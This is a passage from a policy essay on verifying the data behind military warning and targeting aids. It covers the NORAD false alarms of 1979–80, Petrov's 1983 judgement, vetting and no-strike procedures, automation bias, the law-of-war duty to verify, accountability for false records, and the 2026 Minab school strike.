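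GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that test data had entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that four months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

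The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives most of the timings:

- At the start, SAC's display showed two missiles, and the number quickly rose to 200.
- Within two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars.
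- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, officers ended the conference they had called to assess the threat. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts disagreed.

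Investigators traced the false alarm to a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the communication lines. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, which turned routine tests into false warnings. NORAD's own displays received their data by another route, so its staff saw no missiles and could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

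Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received three phone calls during one of these alarms, but sources disagree about which. Robert Gates, a former colleague, retold Brzezinski's account in his memoirs, so the story is second-hand. The first call reported 250 missiles and the second 2,200. The third came a minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, and reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits the June alarm, and a fault that turned zeros into 2s could have produced 2,200, though not 250.

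The sensors could also have misled the command posts by coincidence. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of its troop training, and the track of one suggested that it might land in the United States. If the chip had failed during such a launch, the sensors would have detected real missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

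### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Checking a computer's output against its sensor data does not help when the sensor is wrong. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre near Moscow that had to confirm such warnings.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the geometry in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was looking towards a missile base in Montana, with the sun directly in line behind it. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors, and each report of a launch may have come from a different cloud. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background sunlight, but in this rare alignment that angle made the reflection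 stronger.

Petrov judged that the reports were false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) relays his account to the Washington Post, in which he described 15 seconds of shock and a decision in under five minutes. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles.

Physics Today and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* add a second reason, which is that Soviet ground radars showed no attack. But the radars could see a missile only once it had risen above the horizon, which gave at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would therefore have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the lack of radar detections was not yet evidence and could only confirm his decision later.

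His early judgement depended on what he believed about American strategy and on his doubts about the new satellites. He was right, but an assumption about how an enemy would attack is weaker evidence than a reading from an independent sensor, because the enemy can choose to attack differently.

| | November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computers reported | A large-scale attack | 2 missiles, then 200 and more | 5 missiles |
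| Where the error arose | Test data in live computers | A chip in the communications system | A satellite's heat sensor |
| Evidence against the report | Satellite data | Satellite and radar data, and conflicting displays | The small number of missiles, and later the ground radars |
| Time | About 6 minutes until satellites failed to confirm it | Doubts within minutes, 32 minutes to close | Under 5 minutes to Petrov's decision |

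The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in a different orbit, so that it could see the US missile fields from two very different angles. The sun could not produce the same reflection at both angles at once. Both satellites used heat sensors, so they were independent only for faults that depend on the viewing angle, such as reflections.

### Vetting, validation and no-strike lists

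To check targeting data, US forces rely more on staff procedures than on separate sensors. Staff first vet the intelligence behind a target, then validate the target by testing the attack against the commander's objectives and the law. Despite its name, validation does not check the data, so staff who skip vetting may apply the law carefully to a building that the file describes wrongly.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) set out standards for developing targets in a 230-page manual. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's warning that a lack of care can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that a target must be vetted before intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the Defense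 Intelligence Agency can approve it. Before vetting begins, the target's electronic folder must contain at least minimal entries on the likely harm to civilians and on the balance between intelligence gained and lost by attacking. For example, destroying a radio station ends any chance of listening to it.

Required entries ensure somebody has considered these subjects, but a complete folder can still be wrong. The questions for commanders that Popular Science quotes from the manual are about how an attack would affect the enemy and how the enemy would react. A planner could answer both thoroughly for the warehouse in the river port while mistakenly believing it held ammunition.

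A no-strike list depends on people nominating sites for it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) procedure, since replaced by a later edition, staff identify and describe a protected site, nominate it, verify it, obtain approval and distribute the list. There is also a procedure for changing a site's status. If a search finds nothing near a target, there may be nothing to protect, nobody may have nominated a nearby clinic, or the list may have an old address, as it did for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

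The published US rules only partly show which checks are compulsory:

- Vetting is mandatory for targets that need the intelligence agencies' approval, and so are the minimum entries in the folder. The 2016 manual also sets a timetable for "expedited" vetting, so staff can shorten the process.
- Validation is a standard stage of joint targeting doctrine. A commander has to follow joint doctrine but may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.
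- The no-strike process is Pentagon policy, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) made explicit.
- Running an aid's rules again with changed facts, as in the warehouse case, is good practice and is not part of the definition of vetting or validation.

These editions may not describe today's requirements, because the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 is not public.

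Some people also have more power than others to stop an attack. Vetters can withhold approval of the intelligence, lawyers can advise against an attack, and the commander can refuse it or call it off. An analyst who notices a mistake may only be able to tell someone else. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target telephoned his colleagues, but his call did not suspend the strike.

The missile-warning system of 1980 assigned these powers more clearly. A duty officer could call a conference about ambiguous data. NORAD's commander decided whether the data showed a threat, and each further step brought in more senior people. A targeting headquarters could similarly let any analyst suspend a nomination for 12 hours, and require a named senior officer to give written reasons for lifting the suspension. Analysts would use this power only if it didn't put their careers at risk. Petrov, for example,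 believed that the investigators of the 1983 alarm had tried to make him a scapegoat.

### Letting software check the records

Software can look at far more records than any reviewer. Four kinds of automated check are useful, and each has its own blind spot.

The simplest check is an expiry date, after which the aid stops using a record until somebody confirms it. Suppose a database holds 10,000 records, 1% of sites change use each year, and confirming a record takes two hours. If records expire after two years, about 2% will be wrong by the time they expire, and confirming them will take about six full-time analysts. If they expire after five years, nearly 5% will be wrong by then, but the work will take only two or three analysts. Records of sites that change often could expire sooner than records of dams and runways.

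Expiry dates have to count from the last observation, and they should work differently for targets and protected sites. An expired target record should block a recommendation. But if an expired hospital record is deleted, an aid that treats anything unrecorded as false will operate as if there were no hospital. Protected sites should therefore stay on the no-strike list until somebody confirms that they are gone.

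Software can also compare old and new satellite images and flag sites that look different. It detects demolished buildings and new fences more easily than changes of use, such as a clinic moving into an unaltered barracks. Shadows, snow and parked cars can cause false alerts. If the original label was wrong, an unchanged image will seem to support it.

A search of public sources, such as maps, business registers and websites, may find what the intelligence databases lack, like the port's list of tenants. But public maps copy from one another, an enemy can plant a false page, and many real places have no web page. A search can also show a website's owner that somebody is interested in a particular building. Since the strike in Minab, Maven has gained new tools for this general kind of check.

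Finally, software can alert staff when databases disagree. This takes little effort once the software can match different spellings of the same place name, but it finds only inconsistencies. It would have missed the error about the Belgrade embassy because the databases agreed with each other.

An automated check can also miss the error it was built to catch. After the false alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD installed software to catch any repeat of the error. Three days later, it restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred, the software did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD's staff recognised the error at once because they were still comparing the reports with the sensors.

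If people stop making such comparisons because they trust the checker, they may be worse off than they were without it. Suppose analysts catch 80% of false records when they work without software, but only 20% of the false records that a checker has passed. If the checker catches 90% of false records, the share that gets past both falls from 20% to 8%, but if it catches only 60%, the share rises to 32%. The checker has to catch at least 75% to make up for the analysts' lower vigilance.

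A checker can perform well on average and still miss a dangerous type of error. In an invented example, if a checker catches none of the buildings whose use has changed but whose exterior has not, the share of those errors that gets through rises from 20% to 80%. Skitka's students became less vigilant in the same way.

The wording on the screen can reduce this risk. Unlike a green tick, "Roof and fence unchanged since 2021, use not checked" shows an analyst what remains to be done. A unit can also plant errors that the checker cannot catch, then test whether its analysts still find them.

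NORAD's later measures combined automated checks with human ones. It added a display of its outgoing messages, programs that traced each message through the system, and an alarm for any message that reported attacking missiles. It also stopped testing its lines with messages in the attack format. GAO (1985) reported that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the earlier false alarms, but that false events were still occurring.

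### When checking takes time that an opponent can use

Commanders can object that an opponent will use the time they spend checking. A missile launcher may drive away, and a ship may be sunk while its crew waits to be certain. Repeated checks that find nothing wrong also take staff away from other work. The objection is sound for some targets, and a rule requiring two and a half hours of checking per target would make it impossible to attack mobile ones.

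The harm from delay varies greatly, though. Suppose 5% of recommendations to attack warehouses and other buildings are wrong, and a two-hour check catches four-fifths of the errors. For every 1,000 recommendations, the check prevents 40 wrongful attacks. If 1% of genuine targets lose their value in two hours, the delay means losing nine or ten of them. The check is therefore worthwhile unless attacking the wrong building is less than about a quarter as bad as losing a genuine target.

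For 1,000 mobile launchers, the check also prevents 40 wrongful attacks, but if 60% of launchers leave within two hours, it lets 570 genuine targets escape. The check is then worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than about 14 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. A commander might accept that ratio in a city but not in an empty desert. A ten-minute check that caught half the errors might be better in both places.

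The reviewer can choose the checks that fit the time available.

| Time available | Checks that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | Only those the crew has done in advance | A missile approaching a ship |
| About ten minutes | The trace, the dates, changing the facts, and one direct look at a sensor | A launcher that may move |
| Several hours or more | All six steps | A warehouse |

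Checking data in advance matters most for decisions that must be made quickly. A crew can compare the ship's position with a second navigation source every hour, so that nobody has to do it when an aircraft approaches. Analysts can confirm the records of likely targets and nearby hospitals before a war begins. If a headquarters neglects these checks in peacetime, it is partly responsible for being short of time later.

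Commanders can also gain time by taking reversible precautions. In June 1980, SAC started its bombers' engines because aircraft on the ground were vulnerable, then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, since sending the bombers to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

But an opponent may misread such precautions. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see the American preparations on their own warning systems and respond in kind, a US defence official would not rule it out. SAC later changed its procedure. According to NORAD's *3/6 June False Indications*, a set of talking points from July 1980, the bombers would no longer prepare until NORAD had enough confidence in its system or the sensors supplied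 data directly. This reduced the risk of a false alert but gave the crews less time to escape a real attack.

The same system shows how a force can save its most disruptive measures for a few cases. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, only four times in 1979 and 1980. They had never held the final kind, which would have included the president. A few people could complete most of the checks quickly.

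This approach can also fail if people stop taking alarms seriously. Brown told Carter that he was determined to keep false alarms from leading staff to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of the bad data. A unit should therefore practise with true warnings mixed among false ones, and measure how long it takes to recognise each.

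Before anyone presses them to act, commanders also need to decide how much time they have. A goal of 100 attacks a day is a deadline that the headquarters has set for itself, and a warehouse will still be there tomorrow. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an aid, and prepare to adjust its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Commanders could also list the checks that staff may skip for each kind of target, and require anyone who skips one to record the reason. If most nominations of fixed buildings then prove to have had expedited vetting, the commander will know that the pressure is coming from the headquarters' own schedule.

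## What law and policy require before acting

Commanders can let staff skip some checks when time is short, but the law of armed conflict sets a minimum. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules apply whether or not software contributed to the decision.

| Article | Rule | Consequence for stored data |
|---|---|---|
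| 52(2) | An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" | A record of past military use is not enough |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military | Somebody has to test the record |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian | "Unknown" means civilian |
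| 52(3) | In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use | The same holds for these buildings |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Planners must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Planners need current information about who is nearby |
| 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military | A late correction has to reach somebody who can stop the attack |

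The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty accepts that commanders cannot know every target personally and must rely on what others tell them. But it adds that commanders must ask for more information if they have even slight doubt, and that evaluating the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy".

A rule-based aid can easily reverse the presumption of civilian status. The ship's aid did so when it treated a missing transponder reply as a "no". Programmers could instead write the presumption as a rule, so that the aid does not recommend attacking a building unless someone has recently confirmed its military use.

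The presumption helps only when someone is in doubt. If the database lists a school as a barracks, an officer who reads the entry may see no reason to doubt it. The duty to verify should lead the officer to check the entry and find any reason for doubt.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, including Britain, France, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it.

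States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, the practices that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. A 2005 Red Cross study concluded that the duty to verify targets is part of customary law. The United States and Israel accept that they must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

The presumption in case of doubt is less settled. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the available information, and that it does not override their duty to protect their own troops. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a July 2023 revision, it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military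 objectives. But a false database entry is also available information, so an officer could think the word "barracks" was enough to end the presumption.

None of these texts says how much doubt is too much. In the earlier warehouse example, the reviewer first thought it 70% likely that the building held ammunition. The remaining 30% is more than the "slight doubt" that the commentary says should prompt further inquiry, but lawyers could disagree about whether it is "substantial doubt".

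### What "feasible" means when software sets the pace

Britain's declaration defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, to which the United States is a party, uses nearly the same definition. Commanders therefore have to make the checks that are practical in the circumstances, but not every check that is technically possible.

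A faster aid can make more checks practical. If software can compare a target with every available register of schools in ten seconds, a commander can hardly claim there was no time to check. Zhou and Greipl, researchers at the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, suggest that aids could also search public sources for signs of civilians near a target.

The same speed can leave less time for checking if a headquarters uses it to attack more targets. Suppose 20 analysts work eight hours a day, and each target takes them two hours to research and two hours to verify. They can complete 40 targets a day. If an aid cuts the research to 10 minutes and verification still takes two hours, they can complete 73. If the commander demands 400 a day, they have 24 minutes for each target, which leaves 14 for verification.

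Military considerations help determine how much checking is feasible, so the commander could argue that only 14 minutes is feasible now. That may be true for missile launchers about to move, but the argument is weak for 400 fixed buildings, because the two-hour check is as practical as it was before the aid arrived. If a self-imposed quota could lower the legal standard, a headquarters could excuse almost any lack of checking by raising its quota.

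In observations published with Holland Michel's report, the ICRC warns that a faster pace endangers civilians if it prevents staff from considering information from different sources. It points out that armed forces already recognise deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Courts and inquiries may also consider how precautions performed across many attacks. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It wrote that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. This is a reasonable way to judge a system, but it requires counting the failures. A force that investigates only the mistakes that become public will overestimate how well its precautions work.

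### Whether relying on an aid can satisfy the duty

One argument for relying on an aid is that commanders seldom see a target themselves and already depend on analysts, radar and maps. If tests show that an aid mislabels 2% of civilian buildings as military, while analysts working alone mislabel 6%, ignoring the aid would be less careful than using it. On this view, a commander can meet the duty by using an aid whose error rate is known for the conditions at hand and whose data are recent and traceable.

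The ICRC agrees that aids can help commanders assess the available information, but insists that people must make the legal judgements themselves. Deciding whether an object is a lawful target requires considering information from all available sources, and the ICRC says that relying solely on one aid's output for this decision "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". Its observations focus on learned models, but the same reasoning applies to a rule-based aid, because an aid with perfect rules may still draw on only one database.

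Both sides allow commanders to use an aid's output, but they disagree over whether somebody who knows the aid's error rate must also examine the case at hand. An error rate of 2% is an average over many buildings, so an officer cannot tell from it whether this building's record is ten years old or whether a clinic moved in last month.

Few commanders could show that they know how reliable both the software and the data are. GAO's audit of the main US target database, for example, did not measure how many records were wrong. The argument for a separate human assessment is therefore stronger at present for a fixed target. It is weaker for a missile seconds away from a ship, because the crew may have nothing to examine except the aid's output, so most of the verification has to happen beforehand.

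Requiring a person to make their own assessment does not guarantee a good one. The ICRC warns of a human "rubber stamp" who approves an output without examining it. The people who chose the Belgrade target made their own assessments but repeated one another's mistake.

### When counting replaces judgement

Under the rule of proportionality, a commander who has verified a target must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) argues that numerical tools distort this judgement.

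Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs a higher commander's approval. Suppose the value is 10. A lower-level commander could approve an attack on a nearly useless fuel depot that would kill nine civilians, but an attack that would stop an imminent offensive and kill 11 would need higher approval. The law might well forbid the first attack and allow the second. The cut-off determines only who decides, but busy staff may treat a number below it as proof that the attack is lawful.

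Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. If the software predicts nine deaths and a bus then stops beside the target, a commander may raise the estimate to 12 when a fresh count would give 40. She cites a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, in which an Israeli operator said soldiers could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two and kill up to 20 civilians. The Israeli military says it assesses each attack individually.

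The Pentagon had removed the cut-off value from its targeting doctrine by 2018, but if it removed estimates altogether, a commander might guess low, and nobody could later compare the forecast with the result. Simple formulas are also more consistent than people, as Meehl found. This advantage applies to predicting how many people an explosion will kill, but not to deciding whether those deaths are excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

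Dorsey's evidence shows that the risk is plausible, but not how often numbers change commanders' decisions. Her criticism is strongest where one figure replaces the whole judgement. A display would make that harder if it gave a range, such as 4 to 25 deaths, and listed what the estimate left out. A range can still be wrong if it relies on a false record. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the software may count the children as soldiers.

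### What current policy says about decision aids

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

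Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. That claim is largely right for separate software such as Maven, but too broad for aids built into a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator and help rank them, which describes some functions of Aegis and Patriot. Two aids that give an officer similar advice can therefore fall under different policies because only one is part of a weapon.

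The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which could bring more aids under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing framework.

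The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to military AI more widely. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve AI systems so that they understand the systems' limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but it is not legally binding and does not set a test for the training. Skitka's experiments suggest that the content of such training matters, because explaining automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

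The Red Cross's recommendations deal most directly with decision aids. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge an aid's output, compare it with another source, and have enough time to deliberate. Zhou and Greipl add several limits:

- Armed forces should consider restricting aids to clearly defined tasks or settings.
- They should take particular care with aids that recommend actions or predict what individuals will do.
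- They may need to restrict aids that go on learning while in use.
- They should legally review every aid that contributes to decisions on the use of force, at least as a matter of good practice.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons and "means or methods of warfare". It is less clear whether this includes an aid that only gives advice, so Zhou and Greipl recommend the wider review as policy. A review before purchase could examine the rules and test results, but it could not show whether a database will still be accurate five years later.

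### The draft text on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, includes several clauses that would suit decision aids. Under these clauses, states should reduce automation bias and bias in data sets "as much as possible", provide understandable displays, and train personnel in what the systems can and cannot do.

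But the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Its request that states counter automation bias therefore does not apply when an aid recommends a target and a person decides to fire, even though that person is acting directly on a machine's advice.

The December 2025 draft was also not final. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the parties agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations made late changes and that important paragraphs disappeared. The text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared two days after the agreement. The clause on automation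 bias may therefore have changed. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey joins the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

In November the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty would do little about decision aids if it kept the draft's definition.

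### Who answers for a false record

Many people may handle a false record before someone acts on it. The ICRC holds that responsibility stays with individuals and their commanders, and that nobody can transfer it to a computer program. That principle does not settle which of the people who handled the record should be held responsible.

The operator is usually the easiest person to identify and often the least able to check the record. The operator's criminal liability depends largely on what they knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, an honest mistake of fact can rule out the intent that a war crime requires. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but that negligence was not. An operator who suspected that a record was false and attacked anyway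 would therefore be in a much worse legal position than one who had no reason to doubt it.

Commanders have wider duties because they decide how much checking takes place. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. A commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. But if everyone honestly believed the record, there may be no underlying crime, and the commander is more likely to face military discipline for neglecting a duty.

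The agency that keeps the database may be best placed to correct the record, but its staff may know nothing about the planned attack. The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on attacks. They would rarely include a clerk who typed an entry years earlier, but could include an intelligence officer who proposes a target, as one did in Belgrade.

That case shows how responsibility can weaken as a decision passes through many hands. The review committee thought the bomber's crew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others in 2000, but nobody faced criminal charges.

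The supplier's legal position depends on where the error arose. If an agency provided a false record and the software displayed it accurately, the supplier has a good defence. If the software replaced the date of the last observation with the date of import, the supplier helped make an old record look new. Since 1988, US courts have generally protected military suppliers who followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about.

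Victims may lose in court even when the supplier made a mistake. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in building Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It held that the law barred such claims over combat activities, whether against the government or the companies.

The state can be responsible even when no individual is. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Customary law also attributes the acts of intelligence agencies to the state, so a government cannot escape responsibility because one agency held the correct address and another planned the strike. Governments may still argue that a reasonable mistake is not a violation. The United States paid China $28 million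 for the damage to its embassy and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. In 1996 it agreed to pay about $62 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target or recommendation. This would make it harder for people to shift blame, but it would be unfair if the named person could not see where the data came from or suspend the attack.

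Also naming someone responsible for each record would connect the duty to check it with the power to correct it. The Pentagon has already adopted a similar principle for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and makes developers fully accountable for it. The instruction does not cover entries in a target database. A comparable rule for those entries could require the agency to name who last confirmed each one, and the aid to log which version it used. Investigators could then tell whether the agency had failed to correct the record or the planners had ignored a correction.

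## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The main US target database still classed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), although it had been a school for roughly a decade.

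The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. The fullest account of them comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg relied on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry, so outsiders cannot check most of what follows about the cause.

Officials have said much less. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In May Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with American action, but accounts differ on what he meant. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*,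 writes that the inquiry linked the strike to a US missile, which would come close to an admission. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the inquiry linked it to US strikes on military sites nearby, which would not.

### A school with a military record

The IRGC compound in Minab was a lawful target, and the building that became the school was once part of it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on New York Times reporting and satellite images, says the building was separated from the compound between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. According to the Los Angeles Times, the walls and entrances appear to have been complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

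The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the building did not change. Just Security reports that officers at Central Command used the entry to create coordinates for the strike without checking whether it was still current.

Some US analysts had noticed the changes. In 2019 one of them logged remarks about the site in a system that was not connected to the target database. The correct observation therefore did not reach the target list, which still relied on a false category for the building. If the remarks described new walls without mentioning a school, they would not have established what the building was, but they would have given a planner a reason to check.

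The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That age is hard to reconcile with the changes to the site, because an image taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the walls were two years old and the playground markings at least several months old. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer images would have solved the problem if the old ones predated the changes, but might not have helped if officials had failed to recognise what they saw.

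### From the target list to the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an air assault large enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's target list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order had left less time to finalise them.

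In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, they did much of that work in several minutes using the Maven Smart System. The work includes part of validation, which does not check the data, so doing it faster did not necessarily remove a check. But it left staff less time to open a file and notice something odd.

Planners had a real reason to act quickly, because ships and missile launchers can move once a war has begun and surprise is lost. That reason is weaker for a building, which can't move. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding quickly to an attack. Central Command could have left one doubtful building off a list of 1,000 without delaying the other strikes.

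According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), US officials said that strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said that the school was struck an hour later. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there for morning lessons. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door, and munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile. The attribution to US forces is therefore supported by public evidence as well as by unnamed officials' statements.

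Accounts differ on the number of missiles: the Los Angeles Times reports that two hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security reports three. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A photo caption in Fox News's report mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart, whereas Just Security describes the strikes as coming in rapid succession. A 40-minute gap might have allowed Central Command to see the result of the first strike and stop the next, but if the missiles were already in flight with fixed coordinates, there may have been no chance to do so.

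### How many people died

There is still no final count. The main figures are these:

- 156, including 120 pupils. Minab's prosecutor gave this total on 9 April, and the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cites it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese newspaper report.
- 157, including 123 children. Shalev attributes this count to independent investigators.
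- At least 165, in Just Security's analysis.
- 168, from Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In November Iran's Press TV still used this total and put the number of children at 123, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).
- At least 175, reported on 11 March by Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*.

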